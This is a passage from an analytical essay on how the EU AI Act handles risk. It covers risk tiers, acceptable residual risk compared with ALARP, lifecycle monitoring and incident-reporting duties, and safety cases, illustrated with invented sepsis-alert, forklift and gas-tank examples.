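| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet | Ban |
| High risk | Controlling an electricity grid; assessing creditworthiness; sorting job applications | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and the Act's other high-risk duties |
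| Limited risk | Chatbots; realistic fake images | Duties to tell people that they are dealing with a machine or looking at AI-generated content |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters; AI in video games | No specific duties |

One duty, on staff knowledge of AI, applies in every tier. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough, but since the 2026 amendment they only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

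The Act defines risk as probability combined with severity, but nobody calculates either to place a system in a tier. A bakery that uses AI to choose one apprentice and a multinational that uses the same AI to reject 100,000 applicants are both using a high-risk system, although an error could harm far more people at the multinational. The tiers are easy to apply because a provider can usually look up its product in a list instead of commissioning a study whose result would be open to dispute.

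Risk tiers create what Kaminski calls "cliff effects", where a small difference between two systems can lead to a large difference in duties. The provider of a system with a listed use can leave the high-risk tier by documenting that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Converting job applications into a common format might qualify. But if the converter drops foreign qualifications it doesn't recognise, a recruiter who sees only the converted version will reject good candidates, and the harm will be much the same as if a high-risk system had ranked them badly.

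When legal duties rise sharply at a risk threshold, lawmakers tend to respond by moving the threshold. According to the European Union's amending regulation of 2026, the old definition of a safety component risked extending the high-risk tier beyond what the risk-based approach justified, so the legislature narrowed it. The change may well remove some harmless systems from the tier, but it does not address dangerous systems that fall just outside it.

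### Judging the remaining risk acceptable

A provider of a high-risk system can't remove every risk, and what is left after it has taken precautions is the *residual risk*. Under Article 9(5) of the Act, the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, must be such that it "is judged to be acceptable". The text in the European Commission's *Article 9* sets an order for reaching that point:

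1. Eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, add measures to control the risks that remain.
3. Give deployers the necessary information and, where appropriate, training.

This order is similar to Leveson's and to the one in the Machinery Regulation. Providers must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and take into account what deployers are likely to know and the context in which they will probably use the system. Under Article 9, risk management is also a continuing process.

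But Article 9(3) limits all of this to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. In the sepsis example, the vendor must consider whether its threshold produces too many false alarms, because it can change the threshold. It can't hire nurses, so a danger that comes only from a shortage of staff is largely outside the article. The limit is fair to the vendor, but read literally, it would also exclude a serious danger that no design change or warning could reduce, even though that danger might be the best reason not to sell the system. An authority could answer that the "overall residual risk" includes such dangers, and this seems the more sensible reading.

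Article 9(5) requires that the remaining risk "is judged" acceptable but does not specify who judges it. In practice the provider judges first, and for most listed uses it also carries out its own conformity assessment. An authority may later disagree. During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed that providers involve experts and outside stakeholders in reducing risks where relevant, and that the remaining risk be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The final text omits the outside stakeholders and the word "reasonably".

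Technical standards may fill part of this gap. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded standardisation project, treats defining acceptable residual risk as a key task in its description of the planned European standard on AI risk management. That standard is not ready. In October 2026 the European Parliament's research service reported that one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had come out that month and that the rest were still in development. Providers preparing for December 2027 must therefore reach an acceptable level of risk, but for now they have no official account of what that level is.

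### As low as reasonably practicable

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires every employer to protect its workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had already interpreted "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. An employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Engineers call the resulting standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

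Teichmann, in *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the AI Act in the same way. Safety engineers using ALARP often divide risks into three zones: intolerable, tolerable only if the company has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable, and broadly acceptable. Teichmann matches the Act's bans to the intolerable zone, its high-risk tier to the middle zone, and its two lower tiers to the acceptable zone. On this reading, a provider of high-risk AI must keep reducing risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. Teichmann adds that the acceptable level of risk will fall over time. For example, some bias may be acceptable while developers can't remove it, but not once they know how.

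Teichmann's comparison with ALARP makes Article 9(5) easier to apply, but the match is loose. ALARP zones describe the assessed risk of a particular activity, whereas the Act's tiers describe kinds of use, so a system in the high-risk tier may be very safe. The British duty applies to bakeries as well as chemical plants, but the Act imposes no risk-management duty on minimal-risk AI. The British duty also falls on the employer, who controls staffing, training and speed limits in a warehouse, while Article 9 applies to the provider. In that respect, ALARP is closer than Article 9 to a duty on the whole system.

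The wording of Article 9(5) is also a problem, because it requires design measures as far as "technically feasible", and many feasible measures are ruinously expensive. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) shows that the Commission has taken a strict view before, objecting in 2010 to an international standard for medical devices that treated "as far as possible" as equivalent to ALARP. The standards body then clarified that manufacturers could not take economic considerations into account in Europe. Certification bodies complained that they no longer knew when manufacturers could stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised their clients to put the economic analysis in a separate document.

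An invented example shows why the choice of rule matters. Suppose an extra sensor for the forklift costs €10,000 and lowers the chance of a fatal collision during the forklift's life by 0.001. If preventing one death is worth €2 million, the expected benefit is 0.001 × €2 million, or €2,000, which is a fifth of what the sensor costs.

| Rule | Must the manufacturer fit the sensor? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cost-benefit analysis | No, because it costs more than its benefit |
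| As low as reasonably practicable | Yes, unless five times counts as grossly disproportionate |
| As far as technically feasible, whatever the cost | Yes, and it would still have to at €1 million |

Fraser and Bello y Villarino recommended ALARP as a compromise. It allows companies to consider cost but favours precaution, and some practitioners require a greater disproportion between a safety measure's cost and its benefit before a company can reject it as the risk grows. They also point out that safety measures can make a product less useful. For example, governments do not set speed limits at five kilometres per hour, and a surgical instrument with too little power to cut is no safer for a patient who needs the operation.

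The final Act doesn't adopt ALARP by name. Teichmann can point to the word "reasonably" in Article 9(3) and to Article 9(4), under which providers seek "an appropriate balance" when they implement the requirements. Supporters of the strict reading can point to "technically feasible" and to the Parliament's failure to get "reasonably" into Article 9(5). I think Teichmann's reading is more workable, because under a rule that ignores cost, manufacturers can't tell when they may stop reducing risk and are tempted to hide their reasons. The Commission could settle much of the uncertainty through guidance, preferably before the duties apply, rather than leave it to the first court case.

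### The objection to probability

The sensor calculation depended on how much the sensor would reduce risk, which few manufacturers would know. If the reduction were ten times larger, the benefit would be €20,000 and even ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require the sensor. If it were ten times smaller, the sensor would cost 50 times its benefit.

System safety engineers object to basing safety decisions on such figures. An engineer can estimate how often a valve sticks by studying thousands of similar valves. A new AI system has no such history, and much of its risk comes from circumstances outside it. A program with a design error may fail every time a certain situation occurs, so the chance of an accident depends on how often it occurs. In the warehouse, that depends on where staff stack boxes and whether drivers have started to go faster. An estimate made before the sale can therefore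 be wrong a month later, even if the AI hasn't changed.

Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, accepts part of this. His *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes risks, whose probability people can calculate, from uncertainties, which they know about but can't quantify. There are also dangers that nobody has thought of. Multiplying probability by severity works only for the calculable risks.

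Testing is of limited help in judging whether a risk is acceptable. Article 9(8) requires providers to test high-risk systems against "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. To be 95% confident that the forklift's AI misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a miss; for fewer than one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million. The trials must also resemble conditions in the warehouses where people will use the truck. Even then, they measure how reliably the AI detects pedestrians, not the probability that someone dies.

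The problem is worst for rare disasters. Suppose one AI system controls the cooling of a large tank of toxic gas, and another dispatches ambulances. Over the life of each system, there is a 0.001 chance that the gas escapes and kills 1,000 people, and a 0.1 chance that the ambulance system breaks down and 10 people die.

| | Gas tank | Ambulance system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the accident | 0.001 | 0.1 |
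| Deaths if it happens | 1,000 | 10 |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Expected deaths if the chance is uncertain by a factor of ten | 0.1 to 10 | Not applicable, because past breakdowns give a good estimate |
| Can a designer remove the dangerous state? | Yes, by not storing the gas | No, but a fallback can shorten a breakdown |

The two are equally serious by expected deaths. But if experts know the chance of a gas release only within a factor of ten either way, the release could be ten times as serious as the ambulance breakdown or a tenth as serious. If chances of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 are equally plausible, their average is 0.0037, which gives the gas tank 3.7 expected deaths and puts it first. Almost all of that figure comes from the highest guess, and an expert who thought that guess far-fetched would get a different ranking.

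An engineer doing a hazard analysis asks whether each system's dangerous state has to exist. A plant that uses a deadly gas might make it in small amounts as needed. A leak could still injure workers, but there would never be enough gas to kill 1,000 people, however likely a leak was. Nobody can design an ambulance service that never breaks down, so the engineer would look for ways to notice a breakdown quickly and let staff send ambulances by hand. In both cases, the analysis leads to a useful change without requiring an estimate of probability.

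It doesn't show whether removing the gas tank is worth the cost. With a death again valued at €2 million, removing the tank is worth between €200,000 and €20 million. If the redesign costs €150,000, the plant should do it even on the lowest estimate. If it costs €5 million, the answer depends on the uncertain probability, though ALARP would favour doing it. So the objection to probability is a good reason to look for a safer design first and to give estimates as ranges, but not to do without estimates.

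### Why regulators must rank, and Ebers's complaint

The best reply to the system-safety objection is that regulators have limited time. A regulator that can inspect only 100 of 5,000 systems a year has to choose which ones. If it refuses to compare risks, it will choose on some other basis, perhaps news coverage or how close the firms are to its office. It can't use hazard analysis to choose, because hazard analysis doesn't rank the hazards it identifies.

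Rough estimates are often good enough to decide what to inspect first. Suppose a spam filter's expected deaths are 0.0001, again uncertain by a factor of ten either way. Its range of 0.00001 to 0.001 is far below the gas tank's 0.1 to 10, so the regulator can safely inspect the gas tank first. The estimates fail to rank two systems only when their ranges overlap, as they do for the gas tank and the ambulance system. This supports using a few broad tiers without fine distinctions within them.

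Ebers defends risk-based regulation on similar grounds, because it directs scarce resources to the most dangerous products, but argues that the AI Act isn't truly risk-based. In Ebers's view, the Act doesn't weigh a system's risks against its benefits or count the harm people suffer when a useful system stays off the market. Its categories rest on too little evidence, and legislators fixed most of them in advance instead of requiring case-by-case assessment. Ebers also criticises the Act's broad definition of AI, its overlap with other laws, its treatment of general-purpose models, and its use of a risk-based approach to protect fundamental rights. Ebers concludes that the Act regulates too much in some areas and too little in others.

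CCIA Europe, an association of computer and communications companies, supported the paper. Ebers acknowledges this and describes the research as independent. The association then publicised it under the headline *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024), stressing overregulation and compliance costs. Its members would gain from lighter duties, which is a reason for caution about claims of excessive burdens. The support doesn't affect the point about fixed categories, which readers can check against the Act, and Kaminski made a similar point without the association's support.

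The argument about benefits is harder to assess. If an AI system finds cancers that doctors miss, delaying it can lead to deaths, and a regulator that counts only the harm from its errors will be too cautious. But the benefits and harm may fall on different people. A fraud-detection system may save taxpayers money while a few families lose their income because of false accusations. Adding up the gains and losses could make a serious wrong look acceptable. Ebers recognises this weakness in assessing risk for society as a whole.

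Ebers and the system safety engineers both think that a list of uses drawn up in advance is a poor guide to the danger of a particular system, although Ebers wants more measurement of risk and the engineers distrust it. Ebers would have regulators correct the list through guidelines, standards and secondary legislation as evidence arrives. A system safety engineer would examine the organisation that uses the system. Under either approach, the bakery and the multinational could be treated differently.

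### Combining tiers with hazard analysis

The two approaches are compatible if each is used for the decisions it suits. Risk tiers can determine who must do a hazard analysis and how closely a regulator will check it. The analysis can then determine what the company must change.

| Decision | Basis | Gas tank | Ambulance system |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much attention does the system need? | Tier, based on the worst credible loss, the number of people exposed and a rough estimate of likelihood | Full analysis and outside review | Full analysis and outside review |
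| What must change? | Hazard analysis | Stop storing large amounts of gas | Detect breakdowns and let staff take over |
| When has the company done enough? | ALARP, with the range of each estimate | When further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, even on a high estimate | The same test, using records of past breakdowns |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | A public standard, on which the people affected have had a say | Regulator and local residents | Regulator and patients |

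If the regulator considers the worst credible loss first, it won't overlook the gas tank just because the owner estimates a very low probability of disaster. It would still use likelihood, because otherwise it would have to treat every remote possibility of disaster alike. The last row is the most difficult, because residents may reject a risk that engineers consider tiny. The company shouldn't settle that disagreement alone, though Article 9(5) now largely allows it to.

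The AI Act already contains one rule of this mixed kind, the new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The legislature decided that this loss is unacceptable, so a provider can't defend a system made to produce such images by pointing to its benefits. For a system with other purposes, such as a general image generator, the ban applies if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation mentions cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its outputs. The provider therefore has to work out how its system could produce the images and then prevent it. Probability still matters, because safeguards can be adequate if they sufficiently reduce the likelihood of such images.

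A regulator that analyses only high-tier systems won't find out that it has put a system in too low a tier. The software that converts job applications would escape analysis because its provider had called it a narrow procedural tool. The law could require a provider that wants to leave the high-risk tier to list the losses its system might contribute to and the hazards that could cause them. This is only the first step of STPA, and requiring a full analysis of every AI system would be wasteful. For the job application software, the list might take an afternoon to write and would probably include "a qualified applicant's record is incomplete when the recruiter reads it".

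## Safety duties across the whole lifecycle

An AI system that was safe when sold can become dangerous later, even if the provider analysed it thoroughly. Its software, the data it receives and the people who use it keep changing. The AI Act therefore gives providers and deployers some duties that last as long as a high-risk system is in use.

### How a safe system becomes dangerous

Rasmussen pictured the drift towards accidents as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the company, crossing the second gives staff more work than they can do, and crossing the third makes an accident possible. The pressure to stay clear of the first two pushes the work towards the third. Safety campaigns counter this pressure only while they last. People notice the first two boundaries every day, in the accounts and in their own tiredness, but they may not know where the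 third is until they cross it.

In March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traced the accident to decisions made separately by several groups. A shipyard had added equipment, lorry companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry company took on too many passengers, all of which made the ship less stable. Managers had also moved the ship to Zeebrugge, which required a different docking procedure, and put the crew under time pressure. Each group was trying to save money in its own work, and none could easily see what the others had done.

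Something similar could happen to the sepsis alert. Suppose the hospital launches it with the original setting and the same 500 septic patients, and then one thing changes each year.

| Year | What changes | Sensitivity | Alarms that staff act on | Septic patients treated because of an alarm | Fall since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | | 80% | 90% | 360 | |
| 1 | The laboratory reports its results in a new format | 76% | 90% | 342 | 5% |
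| 2 | The hospital cuts its night staff | 76% | 84% | 319 | 7% |
| 3 | The vendor retrains the model on other hospitals' patients | 71% | 84% | 298 | 7% |
| 4 | The same doctors start answering another ward's alarms | 71% | 78% | 277 | 7% |

If the hospital investigates only when the number of treated patients falls by more than 10% in a year, it never investigates, although the total fall is 23%. If it compared each year with the launch, it would notice the decline in the second year. A vendor that looks only at sensitivity finds a fall of 11%, and a hospital that looks only at its staff's response finds one of 13%, so someone has to combine the two measurements to see the full effect.

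The figures are invented, but the changes are ordinary. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, stresses that AI systems change frequently. Some systems also perform poorly when conditions change slightly or a case arises that their designers didn't expect. *The Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of *Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection*, gives the example of software that diagnoses heart disease from chest images and is given images of a patient whose organs are mirrored.

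Legislation changes much more slowly. Rasmussen reported that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write detailed safety rules, and that they had come to rely instead on each employer's general duty to provide a workplace free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. The EU has been no faster with AI. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the first high-risk duties start in December 2027. Over such a period, a duty to keep looking for new dangers is more likely to stay relevant than a list of the dangers known at the start.

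### Who owes what under the AI Act

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's lifecycle. In the European Commission's copy of the text, the provider must identify known and foreseeable risks, estimate those that may arise in normal use and foreseeable misuse, evaluate other risks that appear in data from actual use, and adopt measures. The text requires measures only for the risks identified in the first step. But the provider must repeat the process, so a risk discovered in use should count as a known risk at the next review.

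The provider also needs a quality management system under Article 17, meaning written policies and procedures for organising this work. The European Commission's *Article 17* lists procedures for risk management, monitoring after sale, incident reports and communication with authorities. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, also lists roles and responsibilities, supplier management and continual improvement. For the sepsis alert, these procedures should connect the person who reads hospitals' complaints with the person who can change the threshold. They cover the vendor's organisation but not the hospital's.

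Under Article 25, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system by substantially modifying it or putting its own name on it, as activeMind.legal's *Article 25* sets out. The European Commission's *Article 25* adds changes of purpose that make a system high-risk. A hospital that retrained the alert on its own patients might become its provider, as might one that used a general chatbot to decide who gets an intensive-care bed. But a hospital that moves the unmodified alert to a ward with different patients probably remains a deployer. If the vendor's instructions exclude that ward, the hospital breaks its duty to follow them. If they don't, Article 25 is unlikely to cover the move. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification, according to CERRE.

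Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and representative, which might cover the laboratory's new format. It must also monitor the alert. If the hospital has reason to think the alert may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the alert and tell the vendor and the authority.

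Two details make these duties weak against slow drift. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the vendor's instructions don't mention how often staff act on alarms, the hospital has no clear duty under the Act to track it. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period appropriate to its purpose, with a minimum of only six months. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months couldn't compare the system's fourth year with its launch. An authority could reasonably argue that the appropriate period for a system like this is several years.

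Under Article 72, the provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, this includes analysing how the system interacts with other AI systems. Under Recital 155, providers should be able to use this experience to improve their designs. But Article 72 says the data "may be provided by deployers", and Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers only "where relevant". A vendor can't count missed cases of sepsis without the patients' final diagnoses, so it would be wise to secure access to them in the sales contract. The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a harmonised template for monitoring plans, but the 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

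Finally, Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must generally report within 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and correct the problem, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authorities have seven days from the report to take appropriate measures. These can include a recall, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

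For medical devices, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, because EU device law has its own system for reporting deaths and injuries. If a patient died after a missed case of sepsis, the vendor would report the death through that system.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The 2026 amendment postponed Articles 9, 17, 25 and 26, along with the other high-risk duties, until December 2027 or August 2028. It didn't postpone Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter and have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But both concern high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the most natural reading is that the two articles have no practical effect until those rules apply. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents under Article 55.

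Even after these dates, a provider covered by the transitional rule for older designs will have no duty under the Act to monitor them or report incidents, unless it sells them for use by public authorities. This gives the provider a reason to leave a mediocre design alone, since a major safety improvement would end the exemption and trigger all the high-risk duties. A legislature could avoid this by applying the monitoring and reporting duties to old designs too, which would not require anyone to reassess them.

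### The duties compared with a safety control structure

In a safety control structure, each actor needs information relevant to what it can change. The Act's duties meet this standard better at some lifecycle stages than at others.

| Stage | Duties under the AI Act | What a safety control structure would require | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Provider manages risks and sets up a quality system (9, 17) | Constraints for the vendor, hospital, clinicians and regulator | Dangers that only the hospital can reduce |
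| Launch | Deployer follows instructions and assigns oversight (26) | A trial on the ward, with results kept for later comparison | No explicit duty to record a starting point |
| Operation | Deployer monitors and provider analyses data (26, 72) | Figures on patients treated in time, for the vendor and the hospital's managers | Data from deployers are uncertain |
| Change | Whoever modifies the system may become its provider (25) | A new analysis when software, patients, staff or rules change | Changes around the software |
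| Incident | Deployer informs the provider, who reports and investigates (26, 73) | Reports of near misses as well as harm | Most near misses |
| Retirement | No specific duty | A plan for ending use safely | The whole stage |

Most information under the Act goes to the provider. That is sensible when the remedy is a new threshold or better training data, because the provider can redesign the software. But only the hospital's managers can reverse the cut in night staff, and the Act doesn't require anyone to send them the figures, although a competent hospital would do so anyway.

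Technical checks can leave the same gap. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into concrete controls and tests, sorted by whether they concern the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. One test checks that somebody monitors changes in the data. At the hospital, it should catch the laboratory's new format, but not the smaller night shift or the second ward's alarms. The "final product" category includes how people use a system, so a count of patients treated in time would fit there.

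Rasmussen advised making the boundary of safe operation visible to the people who work near it. Adding a larger safety margin alone often fails because people adapt to it and use it up. The hospital could show each ward how many alarms its staff assess in time, next to the level at which the hospital will suspend the alert. Managers who wanted to cut staff would then see how close the ward was to that level.

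#### Near misses

The forklift driver who braked just in time after the AI failed to recognise a colleague had a near miss. Suppose the AI fails this way 100 times across a whole fleet, and drivers prevent a collision 98 times. A manufacturer that hears only about collisions can learn from just two of the 100 failures, and only after people have been hurt.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers actual harm. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, a law firm's annotated copy of the Act, reproduces the list: death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental-rights law, and serious damage to property or the environment. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) warns that even this threshold is hard to apply uniformly. A deployer may still have to report a near miss if it suggests that the system presents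 a risk, but an isolated case could easily go unreported outside the organisation.

The EU already has better models for incident reporting. The Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73 (*Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025*, 2025) are meant to align reporting with the framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wherever possible. The OECD has a separate category, "AI hazards", for events that could plausibly lead to harm. EU medical device law goes further, because its definition of a serious incident includes events that might have led to death or serious injury. Manufacturers must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents.

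It would be better to send reports of near misses to the provider, because a regulator that received every one would have more than it could review. The provider would have to tell the regulator when the number of near misses rises or when one reveals a new kind of failure. Medical device law already requires something close to this for devices such as the sepsis alert. Nothing similar applies to software that sorts job applications, where a near miss might be a good candidate whom the software rejected but a recruiter happened to notice and reinstate.

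#### Retirement

Articles 9 and 72 refer to a system's whole lifecycle or lifetime, but the Act has no article on taking a system out of use. If the vendor of the sepsis alert went bankrupt, the software might keep running on the hospital's computers with nobody to correct it. Switching it off could also be dangerous, because junior doctors who had always worked with the alert might be slow to recognise sepsis without it, and the hospital might have reduced its routine checks because it relied on the alarms. Under a control structure, the vendor would have to give notice before ending support, and the hospital would have to restore those checks and let staff practise recognising sepsis without the alert before it is switched off.

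### Changes agreed in advance

Providers need to be able to update their software, if only to correct faults. Requiring a new assessment for every important update would lead them to put off useful ones, but never requiring reassessment might soon leave a system in use that bears little resemblance to the assessed version.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets a manufacturer agree on certain changes beforehand. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The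 guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may need a new application. It recommends that a plan contain:

1. a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
2. a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including how to collect data, retrain the model and inform users
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

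For the sepsis alert, a plan might let the vendor retrain the model once a year, provided that sensitivity stays at or above 80% and specificity at or above 90% on a fixed set of test cases. The example's third-year update, which reduced sensitivity from 76% to 71%, would have failed this test. If the test cases had included recent patients from the hospital, the vendor would also have noticed that sensitivity was already below 80% before the update.

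The AI Act contains a similar idea. Its definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider planned in the initial conformity assessment, and Article 43 applies this to systems that continue to learn after sale. The main difference is that the FDA examines the plan in the United States, whereas under the AI Act the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess themselves. A provider that approves its own plan may be tempted to describe the permitted changes very broadly. Outside review of the plan alone would cost much less than outside review of every update.

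Plans of this kind control what the manufacturer does to its software, so they would not have prevented the hospital from cutting its night staff. They can also allow an update that makes patients worse off, as when a more sensitive setting produces so many false alarms that staff stop responding. The manufacturer could first introduce each update at a few hospitals and extend it to others only if at least as many septic patients receive prompt treatment as before. The FDA's guidance allows for such a step, since it recommends plans for monitoring performance in real use.

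### The cost of duties without end

Small companies have good reason to worry about duties that last as long as their products. Suppose monitoring the sepsis alert properly costs €100,000 a year, whatever the number of customers. A vendor with 100 hospitals can cover this by charging each €1,000 a year, but one with four hospitals would have to charge €25,000. If those four kept using the alert for ten years after the vendor stopped selling it, the vendor would have to spend €1 million on monitoring with no new sales to pay for it. Such costs might keep some companies out of the market, including some with a safer product. Nobody can yet measure this effect for the AI Act, because its high-risk duties haven't started.

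Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, quality management must be proportionate to the provider's size. Small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises can meet parts of Article 17 in a simplified way, as long as they keep the rigour needed for their systems to comply. These concessions reduce paperwork more than they reduce the cost of collecting data. A vendor whose sepsis alert is used in four hospitals may also have too few septic patients to notice that the alert is getting worse. A register shared by several vendors, or run by the regulator, would help with both problems.

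The other part of the objection is that when several parties have continuing duties, each may assume that another is watching. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers some evidence for this. It describes deployers who read the provider's duties and conclude, "That is the vendor's job." It draws on one adviser's work with clients, so it shows that the misunderstanding occurs but not how common it is.

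The objection is weaker against the Act than against a general duty on everyone involved, because the Act names a party for each duty. The confusion arises where two parties' duties meet, as when the vendor tracks sensitivity and the hospital tracks how its staff respond. The law could reduce this confusion by making one party responsible for the combined result. For the sepsis alert, this should again be the hospital, which has the final diagnoses and treatment records.

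How long the duties last is easier to settle. The law could let a vendor end its monitoring by giving, say, two years' notice. When the notice expired, a hospital would have to stop using the alert or take over the vendor's duties, with the technical documentation it needed to do so. The vendor would know the most it could be required to do, and the hospital would have two years to find a replacement or prepare its staff to work without one.

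## Safety cases, safety management systems and enforcement

In several industries, legislators require companies to explain how they keep a system safe and give an authority the power to test the explanation. Legislators do this because inspectors cannot measure whether a hospital, a software vendor and the alert they share are safe together, as they can measure the thickness of a machine guard. An inspector who visits on a quiet day may also see nothing wrong.

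A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system, such as an oil platform, is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A *safety management system* is the set of roles, procedures and checks through which the organisation running that system finds hazards, controls them and learns from incidents. An authority can act before an accident happens if a company operates without an accepted safety case, breaks the promises it made in one, or lies in one.

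### Offshore platforms after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, leaking gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and the fire killed 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Two neighbouring platforms fed the fire by continuing to pump into the pipelines they shared with Piper Alpha.

The first of the 106 recommendations from Lord Cullen's public inquiry was that the operator should have to submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Until then, inspectors had enforced one set of rigid rules on every installation, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991). Rules of that kind are *prescriptive*, meaning that they specify what a company must do. Under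 *goal-setting* rules, the law sets a result and the company has to show how it will achieve it. Mansfield (1992) explained that the new rules should lead companies to keep improving their safety measures as technology and experience advanced.

British nuclear regulation began using safety cases in 1965, after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain that the reasoning behind safety cases is that developers and operators are best placed to decide how to reach a safety goal, and that detailed standards may lag behind a fast-changing industry. This reasoning fits AI well, although the company that knows a system best may also have the most to lose by admitting that the system is dangerous.

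The offshore regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. Hudson (1994), in *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*, explained that after November 1995 it would be an offence to operate an installation without a safety case approved by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The operator of a production platform or the owner of a mobile rig must show in the safety case that it has identified the hazards that could cause a major accident, that it controls the risks, and that its management system is adequate. It must then follow the procedures it described, which makes them enforceable. Under the UK government's *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), the HSE and the Secretary of State jointly decide whether to accept a safety case.

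Most respondents to a later UK government review thought that a safety case was the most effective way to control major accident hazards offshore. They were companies, safety representatives and regulators who worked with the regime every day, so they knew it well but had also invested a lot in it. British waters have not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, but such disasters are too rare for this to prove much. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that industries have adopted them because they seem sensible.

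### Railways and shared responsibility

On European railways, one company usually runs the train and another manages the track and signals. The EU's Railway Safety Directive of 2016 makes each responsible for its own part of the system and requires them to cooperate on the risks they share. A train company needs a safety certificate to use the network, and to get one it must show that it has a suitable safety management system. It must renew the certificate at least every five years. The track manager needs a similar authorisation, and both must report on safety every year. If the national safety authority finds a serious risk, it can restrict or suspend operations immediately.

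The AI Act requires only the provider to have a quality management system. A law on the railway model would also require the hospital to have a safety management system, and would make the hospital and the vendor agree on how to handle a shared risk such as the alarm threshold.

### Two safety cases for one piece of health software

The English health service already requires safety cases for health software. Its standard DCB0129 applies to the software's makers, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use it. Each party must keep a hazard log, write a clinical safety case, and appoint a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician. The maker gives its safety case to the organisation using the software, which draws on it to write its own.

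For the sepsis alert, the vendor's safety case would cover the software's errors and the patients the vendor tested it on. The hospital's would cover the number of alarms each ward can handle and what staff do when the software is unavailable. DCB0160 also covers taking software out of use, for which the AI Act has no specific duty.

Enforcement is weaker for health software than for offshore installations. The standards have a statutory basis in the Health and Social Care Act 2012, but a hospital can start using software without a regulator having accepted a safety case for it. The main sanction is that health service buyers can refuse software that doesn't comply. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 provides for public censure of suppliers that ignore such standards. A hospital that buys non-compliant software and never writes its own safety case may face no consequence until something goes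 wrong.

### Automated vehicles in Britain

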